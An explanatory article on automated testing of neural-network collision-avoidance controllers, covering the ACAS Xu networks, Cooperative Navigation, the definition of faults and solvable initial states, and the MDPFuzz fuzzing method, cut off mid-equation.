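# Automated testing of learned collision-avoidance and cooperative navigation controllers

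## The controllers, their simulators and what a test is

A collision-avoidance controller repeatedly decides how a vehicle should move so that it does not hit anything. Engineers long wrote the rules for these decisions by hand or computed them into large tables. More recently they have trained neural networks to make the decisions, and nobody can tell by reading a network's weights what it will do in a given situation. One way to find out is to simulate the situation. In automated testing, a program does this many times, each time picking a starting situation, simulating the controller steering through it, and checking for collisions.

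Two controllers appear often in this literature. One is a set of neural networks built for ACAS Xu (Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xu), a system that signals when an unmanned aircraft should turn away from other traffic. The other steers three simulated agents in Cooperative Navigation, a small two-dimensional world that the AI company OpenAI released for research on how groups of agents learn.

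### The Markov decision process

Both problems can be modelled as Markov decision processes. At each step $t$, the world is in a state $s_t$ and the controller chooses an action $a_t$. A transition function $T$ then gives the next state, or the probability of each possible next state, and a reward function $R$ scores the move with a number. The controller follows a policy $\pi$, a rule that picks each action from what the controller observes. The best policy collects the most reward over the whole run, so it may accept a low reward now to avoid a collision ten steps later.

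In an encounter between two aircraft, the controller steers one, called the ownship, to avoid the other, called the intruder. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes the state of the encounter with seven variables. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) gives the values over which the networks operate.

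| Variable | Meaning | Values |
|---|---|---|
| $\rho$ | distance between the aircraft | 0 to 60,760 ft |
| $\theta$ | direction of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading | $-\pi$ to $\pi$ |
| $\psi$ | heading of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading | $-\pi$ to $\pi$ |
| $v_{own}$ | speed of the ownship | 100 to 1,200 ft/s |
| $v_{int}$ | speed of the intruder | 0 to 1,200 ft/s |
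| $\tau$ | time until loss of vertical separation | 0, 1, 5, 10, 20, 50, 60, 80 or 100 s |
| $a_{prev}$ | previous advisory | one of five |

The action is one of five advisories. "Clear of conflict" lets the aircraft continue on its course. Weak left and weak right mean a turn of 1.5 degrees per second, and strong left and strong right mean a turn of 3.0 degrees per second.

The transition describes how the aircraft move. In Bak and Tran's model, each aircraft flies at constant speed $v$ along its heading $\varphi$, so that $\dot{x} = v\cos\varphi$ and $\dot{y} = v\sin\varphi$. The ownship's heading changes at the advised rate for one second, until the next advisory. The model assumes that the intruder flies straight, the sensors are perfect and the ownship follows each advisory immediately. Real encounters are less ideal, but a failure in this model can't be attributed to sensor noise or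 a slow pilot.

The reward penalises a near-collision heavily, and needless alerts and changes of direction lightly.

Under the Markov condition, the next state can depend only on the present state and action. The state variables include the previous advisory because the designers wanted consistent advice. Switching from left to right therefore has to carry a penalty, and the policy can account for that penalty only if the present state includes the last advisory.

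### The ACAS Xu table and the 45 networks

ACAS Xu did not begin as a neural network. Its designers wrote down the probabilities of an encounter and solved the decision process by dynamic programming, a method that computes a score for every advisory in every state:

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,\max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

The score of an advisory is its immediate reward plus the score of the best follow-up in each state that might come next, weighted by how likely that state is. The computation works backwards from the end of an encounter and produces a table of scores. In flight, the system finds the grid point nearest to the current state and issues the advisory with the best score there. To allow for imperfect sensors, the full system averages the scores over several weighted estimates of the true state. Bak and Tran's model assumes perfect sensors and omits this step.

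The table that dynamic programming produced took up hundreds of gigabytes. Using fewer grid points where scores vary smoothly made it 180 times smaller, but the remaining 120 million points, with five scores each, still took up more than 2 gigabytes. Julian and colleagues estimated that older certified avionics could hold a representation of less than about 120 megabytes. Modern hardware can hold the whole table, but certifying new computer hardware for aircraft is slow and expensive.

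So they trained a network to reproduce the table. Their first attempt took all seven state variables as inputs and had about 600,000 parameters. It fitted into 2.4 megabytes and gave a different advisory from the table in about 2% of states, but running it took fifty times as long as a table lookup. They then split the work among 45 small networks, one for each combination of previous advisory (five values) and time to loss of vertical separation (nine values). Each network takes the five remaining variables as inputs (the distance, the two angles and the two speeds) and returns five scores, one per advisory. Julian and colleagues describe six hidden layers of 45 units per network, while the version that Bak and Tran analysed has 50 units per layer.

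At each step, the system selects a network based on its last advisory and the time $\tau$ until loss of vertical separation. If the last advisory was a strong right turn and $\tau$ is five seconds, it runs the network for that pair, and the new advisory helps select the network for the following second. Two aircraft that stay at the same altitude have $\tau = 0$ throughout, so a test campaign made up only of such encounters can exercise at most five of the 45 networks.

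Julian and colleagues trained the network by supervised learning, giving it states with the table's scores as the right answers. An algorithm adjusted the network's weights to reduce the error. Ordinary squared error worked poorly because the best two advisories have nearly equal scores in many states, and a tiny numerical error is enough to swap them. They therefore penalized the network more heavily whenever it scored the best advisory too low or any other advisory too high. In their first network, this raised the share of turn advisories that matched the table from 72–74% to 90–94%.

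The ACAS Xu networks are thus not strictly reinforcement-learning agents, because they were not trained by acting and collecting rewards. Testing studies group them with such agents because one tool can test both. *MDPFuzz* (Pang, Yuan and Wang, 2022) and *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2024) both label ACAS Xu a supervised network and test it with the same procedure as their reinforcement learners. The distinction still matters when a network steers into a collision. The cause may be an error in imitating the table or a bad table entry that the network copied correctly, and a test of the network alone cannot show which.

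On average, the networks imitate the table well. Julian and colleagues simulated 10 million encounters with sensor noise and estimated the probability of a near mid-air collision at 1.451 × 10⁻⁴ with the final networks and 1.472 × 10⁻⁴ with the table. If every encounter counts equally, the difference is about twenty events in ten million, too few to call the networks safer. The networks reversed the direction of a turn slightly more often than the table (3.1% against 2.7%). A first version of the 45 networks, which the team trained before smoothing out some jumps in the table's scores, did clearly worse than the table, with a collision probability of 1.846 × 10⁻⁴.

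### What is in service

Some testing papers don't clearly distinguish the research networks from the certified system. In the introduction to *MDPFuzz*, Pang and colleagues mention the neural-network variants of ACAS Xu and continue, "It has passed NASA and FAA tests", adding that it will soon be on over 30,000 flights and in the US Navy's fleets. A reader could easily take "it" to mean the networks, but the cited sources include a NASA account of a sense-and-avoid flight test and a news item on a Navy plan to fit ACAS Xu to its MQ-4C drones, both of which concern the wider programme. According to Julian and colleagues, ACAS Xu flew successfully on NASA's Ikhana aircraft in 2014. The first paper on compressing its table with a network came out two years later, and in 2018 Julian and colleagues still described neural networks in certified, safety-critical avionics as unprecedented.

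The official standard is a better guide. EUROCAE, which sets European standards for aviation electronics, and its US counterpart RTCA use the same text. Meeting minutes from RTCA (2021) list its approval as DO-386/ED-275. EUROCAE's *Minimum Operational Performance Standards for Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xu (ACAS Xu)* (2020) prescribes the logic down to the algorithm. Manufacturers may choose their programming language and hardware, but their output has to match that of the prescribed algorithm, and an approximation that changes even 2% of the advisories is hard to reconcile with this rule. The second volume of EUROCAE's standard divides the advice between a vertical module, for climbs and descents, and a horizontal module, for turns, and refers to optimised lookup tables. The research networks imitate only the horizontal part.

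*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes the certified tables as holding "the exact decision logic used in operation". The one contrary statement comes from the International Federation of Airworthiness, which writes that "modern implementations" of ACAS X, the family to which ACAS Xu belongs, compress the table with deep neural networks. Neither the standard nor current certification research supports this for ACAS Xu. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, published in August 2026, still examines how such networks might be certified. It builds on a hybrid design that combines the networks with lookup tables, and assesses its evidence against AS6983, an assurance standard that has not yet been published. On this evidence, the certified logic is the table. The standard does not give the number of aircraft that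 carry it.

The public networks may also differ considerably from the current tables. Boniol and colleagues compared the advisories of five of the 45 networks with the certified tables, point by point. Where the table gives "clear of conflict", the networks agreed in 92–99% of states. Where the table calls for a turn, agreement fell to between 57% and 70%. The turn figures are well below the 90–94% that Julian and colleagues measured, but the two teams used different tables. Julian's grid has 120 million points in total, while Boniol's has nearly 90 million for each of the five previous advisories. Part of the gap probably reflects a change in the table since the networks were trained on it, and Bak and Tran's title calls the networks' source an early prototype. Because these are research networks, a collision found in them is at most a hint about the system on an aircraft.

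### Cooperative Navigation

Cooperative Navigation, which some software collections call Simple Spread, is a non-aviation task in which three round agents start at rest on a flat plane with three landmarks. The team's goal is to end up with an agent on every landmark without any collisions on the way. Nobody assigns landmarks to agents, so the agents have to divide them up through their movements.

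Lowe and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, used the task to try out a training method for groups. The agents share a reward of roughly this form:

$$r = -\sum_{j=1}^{3} \min_i \lVert p_i - \ell_j \rVert \; - \; c\,n,$$

where $p_i$ is the position of agent $i$, $\ell_j$ the position of landmark $j$, $n$ the number of collisions at that step and $c$ a fixed penalty. For each landmark, only the nearest agent counts. Two agents crowding the same landmark gain nothing from it and leave another landmark uncovered.

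The three agents are trained by reinforcement learning, and each has two networks, an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy, which turns the agent's own observations into a movement. The critic estimates future reward from the observations and actions of all three agents, and training adjusts each actor to favour actions that its critic rates more highly. Because all the agents are learning at once, each agent's teammates keep changing their behaviour, and a critic that receives everyone's actions can account for the change. After training, the critics are no longer needed, and each actor works from its own observations.

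Pang and colleagues trained their team with OpenAI's code until it reached the performance that Lowe and colleagues had reported. They count any collision between agents as a failure in their test. The training reward, however, gave only a finite penalty for a collision, so a policy could risk collisions to reach the landmarks sooner. Some of the collisions that testers find may therefore result from this trade-off. The ACAS Xu networks have a similar trade-off because they learned to reproduce the table's scores, which weigh the penalty for a near-collision against the penalties for needless alerts and reversals.

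### One test from start to finish

In *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024) define a test case as putting the environment into an initial state, letting the policy interact with it, and passing the result to an oracle, the check that decides whether the run failed.

Suppose the tester picks an initial state in which the ownship flies north at 600 ft/s and the intruder, 30,000 ft straight ahead at the same altitude, flies south at the same speed. If neither turns, they meet in 25 seconds. The last advisory was "clear of conflict" and $\tau$ is 0, so the simulator runs the network for that pair, which takes the five numbers as input and outputs five scores. If strong right scores best, the simulator turns the ownship 3 degrees over the next second, moves both aircraft, recomputes the distance and angles, and runs the network for "strong right, $\tau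 = 0$". Pang and colleagues repeat this loop for 100 steps for both controllers.

For their oracle, Pang and colleagues check for a collision between the aircraft. Bak and Tran use the wider notion of a near mid-air collision, in which the horizontal distance falls below 500 ft while $\tau$ is 0. They check for this once per simulated second, which could miss a fast head-on pass. In the example, the aircraft close on each other by 1,200 ft between checks, but the near mid-air collision zone is only 1,000 ft across. Bak and Tran note that enlarging the sets of states being checked can extend the analysis to continuous time.

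A failed run counts against the controller only if some policy could have avoided the collision from the same initial state.

The tester controls only the initial state. In ACAS Xu and Cooperative Navigation, it determines the whole run, so a failure will recur whenever the run starts from the same state. Mazouni and Gotlieb report no randomness in these two simulators, though they found it in the driving and walking simulators that Pang and colleagues also used. Pang and colleagues left later states alone because altering the scene mid-run breaks its continuity with what came before, and a collision that follows may be one that could never happen.

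### Black-box testing and the price of a run

A black-box tester observes the states, actions and rewards but has no access to the network's weights or the simulator's equations. A white-box tester can also use these internals, for instance to calculate which small change of input would alter the output most. In defence of the black-box approach, He and colleagues argue that modern networks may have millions of parameters and that a user who reaches a controller through a vendor's service cannot look inside it. Pang and colleagues add that a run passes through the simulator at every step, and that the simulator's transitions are often unknown or not differentiable, so the usual white-box calculations cannot be done.

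These arguments are convincing for a self-driving car but less so for ACAS Xu, whose networks are public and have about 11,000 parameters each, and whose flight can be simulated with a few lines of trigonometry. Testers treat these networks as black boxes so that the same tool will also work on less accessible controllers. In doing so, they don't use the access to the networks' internals that makes formal proof possible.

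Both simulators are fast because a step takes only one or three passes through small networks and some arithmetic, with no camera images to draw and hardly any physics. Pang and colleagues report that simulating one second takes about 6 milliseconds for ACAS Xu and 24 for Cooperative Navigation. Their twelve-hour campaigns averaged 161,543 tests of ACAS Xu and 531,200 of Cooperative Navigation. Twelve hours in the driving simulator CARLA allowed about 3,500 tests. Including the testing tool's own work, an ACAS Xu test took roughly a quarter of a second and a CARLA test took more than twelve seconds.

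The Cooperative Navigation figure is too high. Mazouni and Gotlieb found that a programming error made the tool store the final state of a run instead of its initial state, so many later tests began where an earlier run had ended and stopped almost at once. After they fixed the error, the tool completed fewer than half as many tests in the same time.

How densely such a budget covers the initial states depends on how many numbers describe each one. Mazouni and Gotlieb count four for ACAS Xu and twelve for Cooperative Navigation. For ACAS Xu, 160,000 tests would cover a regular grid with twenty values for each number. Even the uncorrected total of 531,200 is only about enough for three values per number in Cooperative Navigation, which leaves most of the space between those values untested.

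## How a fault is defined

The number of failures in a test campaign depends on the oracle as well as the controller. An oracle can reject runs in which nothing went wrong if it is too strict, or pass runs that went badly if it is too lenient. Some collisions are also not the controller's fault, because no policy could have avoided them from the initial state. Testing papers handle these problems differently, so their failure counts do not all measure the same thing.

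### Inconsistent predictions

Testers of image classifiers often have no correct labels to check against, so they look for inconsistent predictions. In metamorphic testing, they change an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output. For example, adding rain to a street photograph should not change how a network classifies a stop sign. In differential testing, they give the same input to several networks and look for disagreement. In both methods, a single inconsistent prediction counts as an error.

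Pang and colleagues argue that counting a single bad decision as a fault is too strict for controllers, which can correct it at the next step. They showed this with a driving policy that had won one track of a competition in CARLA. Two seconds into a run, they forced its steering from almost straight (0.02) to a right turn (0.5). Over the next few frames the steering went back to nearly zero and the car drove on normally.

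The policy then drove 1,000 times from random initial states, for ten seconds or 100 frames each. In some randomly chosen frames, the steering was forced to its extreme left or right.

| Share of frames with forced steering | 1% | 5% | 10% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that ended in a collision | 0% | 1.5% | 2.3% | 6.0% | 11.5% |

This is good evidence against judging a controller by single predictions, but weaker evidence about sustained errors. A forced frame lasts a tenth of a second, and because the forced frames were scattered, lurches to opposite sides could cancel out. Fifty forced frames in a row, all to the left, would probably cause far more collisions.

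Small disagreements between network and table also seem to matter little in ACAS Xu, even though each advisory lasts a full second. Julian and colleagues' networks sometimes departed from the table but had almost the same rate of near mid-air collisions as the table itself. An oracle that counted every departure as a fault would have reported many that made no difference to safety. It would also have missed any collision that occurred when the network correctly reproduced the table's advisories.

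### Collisions

Pang and colleagues count a run as a fault if two aircraft or two agents collide. The fuzzing tool CureFuzz, by He and colleagues, uses the same rule.

For aircraft, the rule needs a distance below which two aircraft count as having collided, because the simulation treats each one as a point and two points almost never meet exactly. Neither team gives this distance when describing its oracle. The usual measure in aviation is the near mid-air collision, for which Bak and Tran use a horizontal distance of 500 ft. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues also look for near mid-air collisions in *Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, where they compare ACAS X with TCAS, the older system it is meant to replace.

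The missing threshold directly affects the results. If two aircraft fly straight and their miss distances are spread evenly around zero, halving the threshold halves the number of failures. The relation is less simple when a controller turns the aircraft away, but a smaller threshold still cannot raise the count. The fuzzing studies' collision counts are therefore not comparable with near mid-air collision rates such as those Julian and colleagues measured.

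In Cooperative Navigation, the agents are discs of a definite size, so contact is easy to define. The oracle checks for contact but not for whether the agents cover the landmarks, which is their task. Three agents that never move will therefore pass every test, since they start apart and at rest, while a team that covers all three landmarks but has one collision on the way will fail. Similarly, an ACAS Xu controller that swerved away from every aircraft in range could pass the collision test but be useless in traffic.

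Some studies of other controllers also check whether the controller completes its task. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* tests agents that play Super Mario Bros. and distinguishes runs that complete the task, complete part of it, or violate safety. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Kang, You and colleagues (2026) fail a CARLA run if the car collides or does not reach its destination within 200 steps. This catches a car that never moves, but it also counts slow driving and crashes together.

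### Low reward

The reward combines safety and progress in one number, so a tester could count a run as a fault whenever its total reward falls below a threshold. According to Kang and colleagues, the fuzzing tool AgentFuzz does this.

In *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023) call a low total reward a reward fault and distinguish it from a functional fault, in which the run reaches a state that violates a requirement, such as avoiding obstacles. A driverless car has a reward fault if it arrives an hour late and a functional fault if it drives past a stop sign without stopping. Skipping the stop may even earn a higher reward because the car arrives sooner. Penalizing unsafe actions does not fully solve this problem, because a run with a functional fault can still have an acceptable total reward.

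In Cooperative Navigation, a threshold on total reward can miss a collision. Suppose that the penalty for a collision is 1 and that each of the three landmarks is 0.5 units from the nearest agent. A team that stands still for 100 steps loses 1.5 per step, or 150 in total, without a collision. A team that closes the gaps steadily over 20 steps loses about 15, plus 1 if two agents touch for one step. If the threshold is low enough for the motionless team to pass, the team that collided passes too.

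He and colleagues therefore do not count a low reward as a failure unless something catastrophic also happens in the run. Zolfagharian and colleagues also leave reward faults aside because they consider functional faults more critical. Fuzzing tools can still use the reward to help choose where to search next, even if they don't use it to decide whether a run failed.

### Solvable initial states

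A collision counts as a policy's fault only if the policy could have avoided it, and Pang and colleagues include this condition in their definition. They call an initial state $S_0$ crash-triggering if a policy $\pi$ starting from $S_0$ reaches a crash state $S_t$ at some $t > 0$. $S_0$ must also be valid, meaning realistic, and solvable, meaning that an optimal policy $\pi^*$ would complete the whole run from $S_0$ without a crash.

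Eniser, Gros and colleagues (2022), in *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations*, object that much earlier work on testing had no such condition. It searched for situations in which a system failed and took for granted that a well-designed system would not have. In fact, traffic can make a crash inevitable, and a walking robot can start in a posture from which no policy could keep it upright. They define a state $s$ as a bug in policy $\pi$ if

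$$P_\varphi(\pi, s) > P^*_\varphi(s),$$

where the left side is the probability that $\pi$ fails when started from $s$, and the right side is the lowest probability of failure that any policy can achieve from there. Without randomness, as in the ACAS Xu and Cooperative Navigation simulations, both probabilities are either 0 or 1. A state is then a bug exactly when $\pi$ fails and some other policy would succeed, which is also what Pang and colleagues require.

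The right-hand side of the inequality, the best possible result from a state, is hard to determine. A tester has to know how an optimal policy would behave, and networks are trained because that is hard to work out directly.

Pang and colleagues say that all their mutated states are solvable, but their support for this varies. In CARLA, the car starts at rest and the simulator ensures that other vehicles won't cause a crash, so a policy that stays put is safe. The same reasoning works for Cooperative Navigation. According to the *evaluation results* page on the project's website, the agents start at rest and do not overlap. If they stay where they are, they never collide, so every such state is solvable.

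This argument covers only states that have that form. Mazouni, Gotlieb and colleagues found a programming error in the Cooperative Navigation code that made many tests begin where an earlier run had ended, and some of those runs had ended in a collision. Agents that begin in contact, or close together and moving towards each other, may have no way to avoid a failure. The solvability of these starts depends on whether the environment's validation module rejected the bad ones.

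Even a correct start may be solvable only in the sense that the agents can avoid colliding by leaving the task unfinished. If two landmarks are closer together than an agent is wide, no team can cover both without contact. The oracle still counts a collision there as a fault, because the motionless policy shows that it was avoidable.

An ACAS Xu aircraft cannot avoid a collision by standing still. Pang et al. cap all speeds at 1,100 ft/s and write that they guarantee an escape from every initial state they use, but they give no minimum distance between the aircraft and no procedure for checking that an escape exists. The best support for the guarantee comes from a later retraining experiment, for which they labelled 13,600 frames from colliding runs by hand with the advisories that would have avoided the collision. That equals 136 runs of 100 steps, about as many as the collisions in an average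 campaign, so they apparently looked for an escape from most of the collisions they found. They do not report simulating those escapes to check that they work. He et al. discard ACAS Xu states outside a permitted range, which checks that a state is legal but not that a collision can be avoided from it.

### A head-on encounter

A short calculation shows why a cap on speed is not enough. An aircraft that flies at speed $v$ and turns at a rate $\omega$ moves sideways from its original course by

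$$y(t) = \frac{v}{\omega}\,(1 - \cos \omega t) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, v\, \omega\, t^2.$$

At 1,100 ft/s, a strong turn of 3 degrees per second takes about 4.2 seconds to move the ownship 500 ft sideways. An intruder flying straight at it at the same speed closes at almost 2,200 ft/s, so the gap shrinks by about 9,100 ft in that time. If the two aircraft start much closer than that and only the ownship turns, a near mid-air collision is unavoidable and can't be used to judge the network.

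| Speed of each aircraft | Turn | Sideways distance needed | Time needed | Distance closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,100 ft/s | strong | 500 ft | 4.2 s | 9,100 ft |
| 1,100 ft/s | weak | 500 ft | 5.9 s | 13,000 ft |
| 600 ft/s | strong | 500 ft | 5.7 s | 6,700 ft |
| 1,100 ft/s | strong | 100 ft | 1.9 s | 4,100 ft |

At starting separations between about 9,100 and 13,000 ft, only a strong turn avoids the intruder, so a network that advises only weak turns is at fault. In the earlier example, the aircraft start 30,000 ft apart and each fly at 600 ft/s. This leaves 25 seconds for a manoeuvre that takes less than six, so a collision there would also be the network's fault.

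The last row shows that the choice of threshold also determines which states are solvable. From 6,000 ft, the ownship can pass the intruder at a distance of 100 ft but not at 500 ft. A collision from that state could therefore be a fault under the 100 ft oracle but unavoidable under the 500 ft oracle.

Lowering the speed cap helps only a little, because the critical distance grows with the square root of the speed. Halving both speeds reduces it by about 30%. A minimum starting distance for each combination of speeds and headings would guarantee solvability. The limits also assume that the intruder flies straight. If both aircraft made strong turns in opposite directions, each would have to move only 250 ft, and a starting distance of about 6,500 ft would be enough.

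Pang and colleagues report neither the collision threshold nor the starting distances, so readers cannot tell how many of their ACAS Xu collisions, if any, fall within these limits.

### Comparing harder and easier states

Eniser and colleagues can identify some avoidable failures without knowing the best policy. They test the same policy from two states, one easier than the other. If the policy succeeds from the harder state and fails from the easier one, the failure was avoidable. This is again a test for inconsistency, but it compares the outcomes of whole runs.

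They call the easier state a relaxation of the harder one. State $t$ relaxes state $s$ if, for every policy that starts from $s$, some policy that starts from $t$ succeeds whenever the first one does. In their highway game, removing a car from the road relaxes the state, because the driver can still do whatever would have worked in heavier traffic.

The same reasoning would apply to a head-on encounter in ACAS Xu. Suppose a network avoids an intruder that starts 15,000 ft away but hits one that starts 20,000 ft away at the same speeds. From 20,000 ft, the ownship could have flown straight until the gap was 15,000 ft and then made the turns that worked. The collision was therefore avoidable and counts as a fault in the network.

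To check one failure, Eniser and colleagues run the policy from up to 500 harder states, stopping if it succeeds from one. They keep each change small because a policy that fails from a given state is unlikely to succeed from a much harder one. The method needs many extra runs, and someone has to work out which changes make a state harder. If the policy fails from all the harder states, the test is inconclusive, so the method can miss faults in a region where the policy is bad throughout.

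In simulators with randomness, Eniser and colleagues also use a quicker test that fixes the random events and checks whether another policy would have succeeded under the same events. This test can count a good decision as a fault, because a decision that leads to a crash in one sequence of events may still be the best one on average. They found thousands of avoidable failures in three simple games with obstacles, but did not test ACAS Xu or Cooperative Navigation.

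### Finding the decision that caused the failure

The definitions above show whether a collision was avoidable, but not which decision caused it. If a car accelerates into a wall, every earlier state in the run from which it could have stopped counts as a bug, including the one where it turned a corner 27 steps before. *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning* (Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues, 2025) defines a fault more narrowly, as a decision by the policy that can take it from a safe state to an unsafe one. A state is safe if some policy can avoid failure from it with certainty.

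For example, two aircraft start 12,000 ft apart and approach head-on at 1,100 ft/s each, while the ownship's network keeps issuing the advisory "clear of conflict". They are 9,800 ft apart after one second and 7,600 ft apart after two. A strong turn at 12,000 ft or 9,800 ft can still prevent a near mid-air collision, but nothing the ownship does at 7,600 ft can. The fault is therefore the advisory at 9,800 ft. A weak turn there would also be a fault, because the aircraft would pass only about 460 ft apart even if strong turns followed from the next second on.

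Jain and colleagues locate such decisions by working backwards through a failed run and checking whether a safe policy exists from each state. Their main algorithm, TarjanSafe, tries each available action in turn, follows it to its possible outcomes and backtracks when it reaches a failure. It stores its results to avoid repeating work for other states in the run.

The tests covered neural-network policies on tasks that included sliding puzzles, trucks that must not drive past the end of a line, and balancing a pole on a cart. Most states took a fraction of a second to check. The algorithm found at least one fault in 86% of the failed runs, and almost always exactly one. The remaining runs may include some that no policy could have saved and some for which the search required too much computation.

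Showing that a state is unsafe takes the most computation, because it means ruling out every alternative, while a single successful alternative proves a state safe. Jain and colleagues also tried a restricted search, which allows the alternative policy to differ from the original in only one or two decisions per run. It usually finished sooner when there was no escape within that limit, but it missed many escapes that required more changes. All of these searches need a model of how each action changes the state. For ACAS Xu, the equations of motion provide that model, but with five advisories to choose from every second, the number of alternatives grows quickly.

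Blaming a single decision can also direct attention to the wrong place. In the head-on example, the advisory at 12,000 ft was already poor, but it does not count as a fault because there was still time to recover. In Cooperative Navigation, the fault would be the action after which two agents could no longer brake or swerve in time, though it might be more useful to know that both had set off for the same landmark many steps earlier. The definition also leaves out the goal, so a policy that avoids failure by circling forever counts as safe.

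### Checking with a second policy

Kang and colleagues use a simpler test of whether a failure was avoidable. When the policy under test fails, they run a second, independently trained policy from the same initial state and count the failure only if the second policy succeeds. In a deterministic simulator, one success proves that the state was solvable. In CARLA the evidence is weaker, because the second policy may have met easier traffic unless the tester can reproduce every random event.

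The check needs only one extra run per failure, but it also needs a second policy that is better than the first. Kang and colleagues found one that never failed in random tests for each of two simpler tasks, BipedalWalker and MountainCar, in which a weak car has to build up momentum to climb a hill. Their best second policy for CARLA failed in 2.5% of random tests, against 7.2% for the driving policy under test. If the first policy also failed from every start where the second failed, the check would discard about a third of the first policy's failures, including any that a better driver would have avoided. The share could be larger in fuzzing, which concentrates on difficult starts. The check therefore tends to undercount faults, and it misses the weaknesses that both policies share.

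The original ACAS Xu table would be an obvious second policy for the check, though Kang and colleagues did not apply the check to ACAS Xu. If the table avoids a collision that the network does not, the start was solvable and the network has imitated the table badly. If both collide, either the table contains a poor entry or no policy could have avoided the collision. For a head-on start, two more runs would help decide between these, one with a strong left turn throughout and one with a strong right turn. If either run avoids the collision, the start was solvable and the table is wrong as well as the network.

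## The first fuzzing study: MDPFuzz

An oracle determines whether a run failed, but the tester still has to choose which initial states to run. The tester can draw them at random or use fuzzing, which makes small random changes to earlier inputs and builds on the promising ones. Software engineers have long used fuzzing to find bugs in ordinary programs. Pang and colleagues applied it to controllers in MDPFuzz, which they present as the first black-box fuzzing framework for models that solve Markov decision processes.

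A software fuzzer usually keeps an input if it makes the program execute code that no earlier input reached. This doesn't work for a neural network, which performs much the same arithmetic on every input. Some testers of image classifiers count the neurons that an input activates, but Pang and colleagues rejected this measure because it often treats neurons separately and doesn't capture how the states in a run depend on each other. MDPFuzz instead keeps an initial state if the run from it earned a low reward or passed through an unusual sequence of states.

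### The search loop

MDPFuzz maintains a corpus, a collection of initial states that it can change further. Each state in the corpus is a seed, and a changed copy of a seed is a mutant. The procedure is as follows:

1. Draw initial states at random to form the corpus, and run the controller from each.
2. Estimate the sensitivity of each seed, meaning how strongly the total reward responds to a small change in the initial state.
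3. Pick a seed with a probability proportional to its sensitivity.
4. Change it at random, within the permitted range, to make a mutant.
5. Run the controller from the mutant and apply the oracle.
6. If the run fails, record the mutant as a failure. If not, add the mutant to the corpus if its reward was lower than its parent's or if its sequence of states was new.
7. Go back to step 3 until the time is up.

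In ACAS Xu, a mutation changes the positions and speeds of the two aircraft. In Cooperative Navigation, it changes the positions of the three agents.

The sensitivity of an initial state $s_0$ is

$$E(s_0) = \frac{|r - r'|}{\lVert \Delta s \rVert},$$

where $r$ is the total reward of the run from $s_0$, $r'$ is the total reward from the slightly different state $s_0 + \Delta s$, and $\lVert \Delta s \rVert$ is the size of the difference. Each estimate costs an extra run.

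High sensitivity usually means the seed lies near a boundary in the controller's behaviour. If an intruder approaches almost head-on, for example, a small sideways shift may decide whether the network turns left or right, and one turn may work much better than the other. If the controller does badly from a seed with or without a small change, the seed has low sensitivity, even though it may be close to many failures. The estimate also depends on a single random change, so it can miss a steep drop in reward in another direction.

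In step 6, MDPFuzz compares a mutant's reward only with its parent's, so a mutant with a fairly high reward can still enter the corpus if its parent's was higher. A mutant that fails does not enter the corpus, so MDPFuzz never mutates a known failure. It can still find many similar failures, because one seed near a dangerous region can repeatedly produce failing mutants.

### The density of a run

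A program could check whether a sequence of states is new by comparing it with every earlier sequence, but this gets slower as the corpus grows. Pang and colleagues timed this method for a CARLA driving policy, using sequences of 100 states with 17 numbers per state. Comparing one new sequence with 1,000 earlier ones took 54 seconds, and comparing it with 3,000 took 157 seconds.

MDPFuzz instead estimates a probability density, a function that is high where earlier runs were common and low where they were rare. The joint density of a run of $M$ states is the density of the first state times the density of each later state given all the states before it. Under the Markov property, only the state immediately before matters:

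$$p(s_0, \dots, s_{M-1}) = p(s_0)\prod_{i=1}^{M-1} p(s_i \mid s_{i-1}).$$

A conditional density is the density of the pair divided by the density of the first member, so

$$p(s_0, \dots, s_{M-1}) = p(s_0)\prod_{i=1}^{M-1} \frac{p(s_{i-1}, s_i)}{p(s_{i-1})}.$$

This makes the estimation problem much smaller. If each state consists of five numbers, a run of 100 states consists of 500, and nobody could estimate a density over 500 dimensions from a few thousand runs. The formula requires only two densities, one over single states, with five dimensions, and one over pairs of consecutive states, with ten. In the CARLA example, the calculation took 0.25 seconds regardless of corpus size. A CARLA test takes much longer than that, but an ACAS Xu test is so short that even a much faster density calculation can take up a good part of the testing time.

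The result is better read as a score for how familiar a run looks than as its probability, because densities can exceed 1. The score can also become very large or very small, since the formula multiplies 99 ratios for a run of 100 states. If every ratio is 1.1, the product is about 12,500, and if every ratio is 0.9, it is about 0.00003. Mazouni, Gotlieb and colleagues found that most values in practice were either close to zero or extremely large, so the exact threshold between "new" and "familiar" mattered little.

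### Two Gaussian mixtures and their update

MDPFuzz estimates the two densities with Gaussian mixture models. A mixture is a weighted sum of bell-shaped distributions,

$$p(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \phi_k\, \mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_k, \Sigma_k),$$

in which component $k$ has weight $\phi_k$, centre $\mu_k$ and spread $\Sigma_k$. Pang and colleagues use ten components for each mixture. With enough components, a mixture can approximate any smooth density.

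The standard way to fit a mixture, expectation-maximization, goes through all the data again whenever new data arrive. Pang and colleagues use an incremental version that they call DynEM. For each component, it stores three running averages: $G_0$ for the weight, $G_1$ for the weighted states and $G_2$ for their weighted squares. When a new state $x$ arrives, the program computes $w = \phi\,\mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu, \Sigma)$, which measures how well the component accounts for $x$, and moves each average slightly towards the new value:

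$$
\begin{aligned}
G_0 &\leftarrow (1-\gamma)\,G_0 + \gamma\, w,\\
G_1 &\leftarrow (1-\gamma)\,G_1 + \gamma\, w\,x,\\
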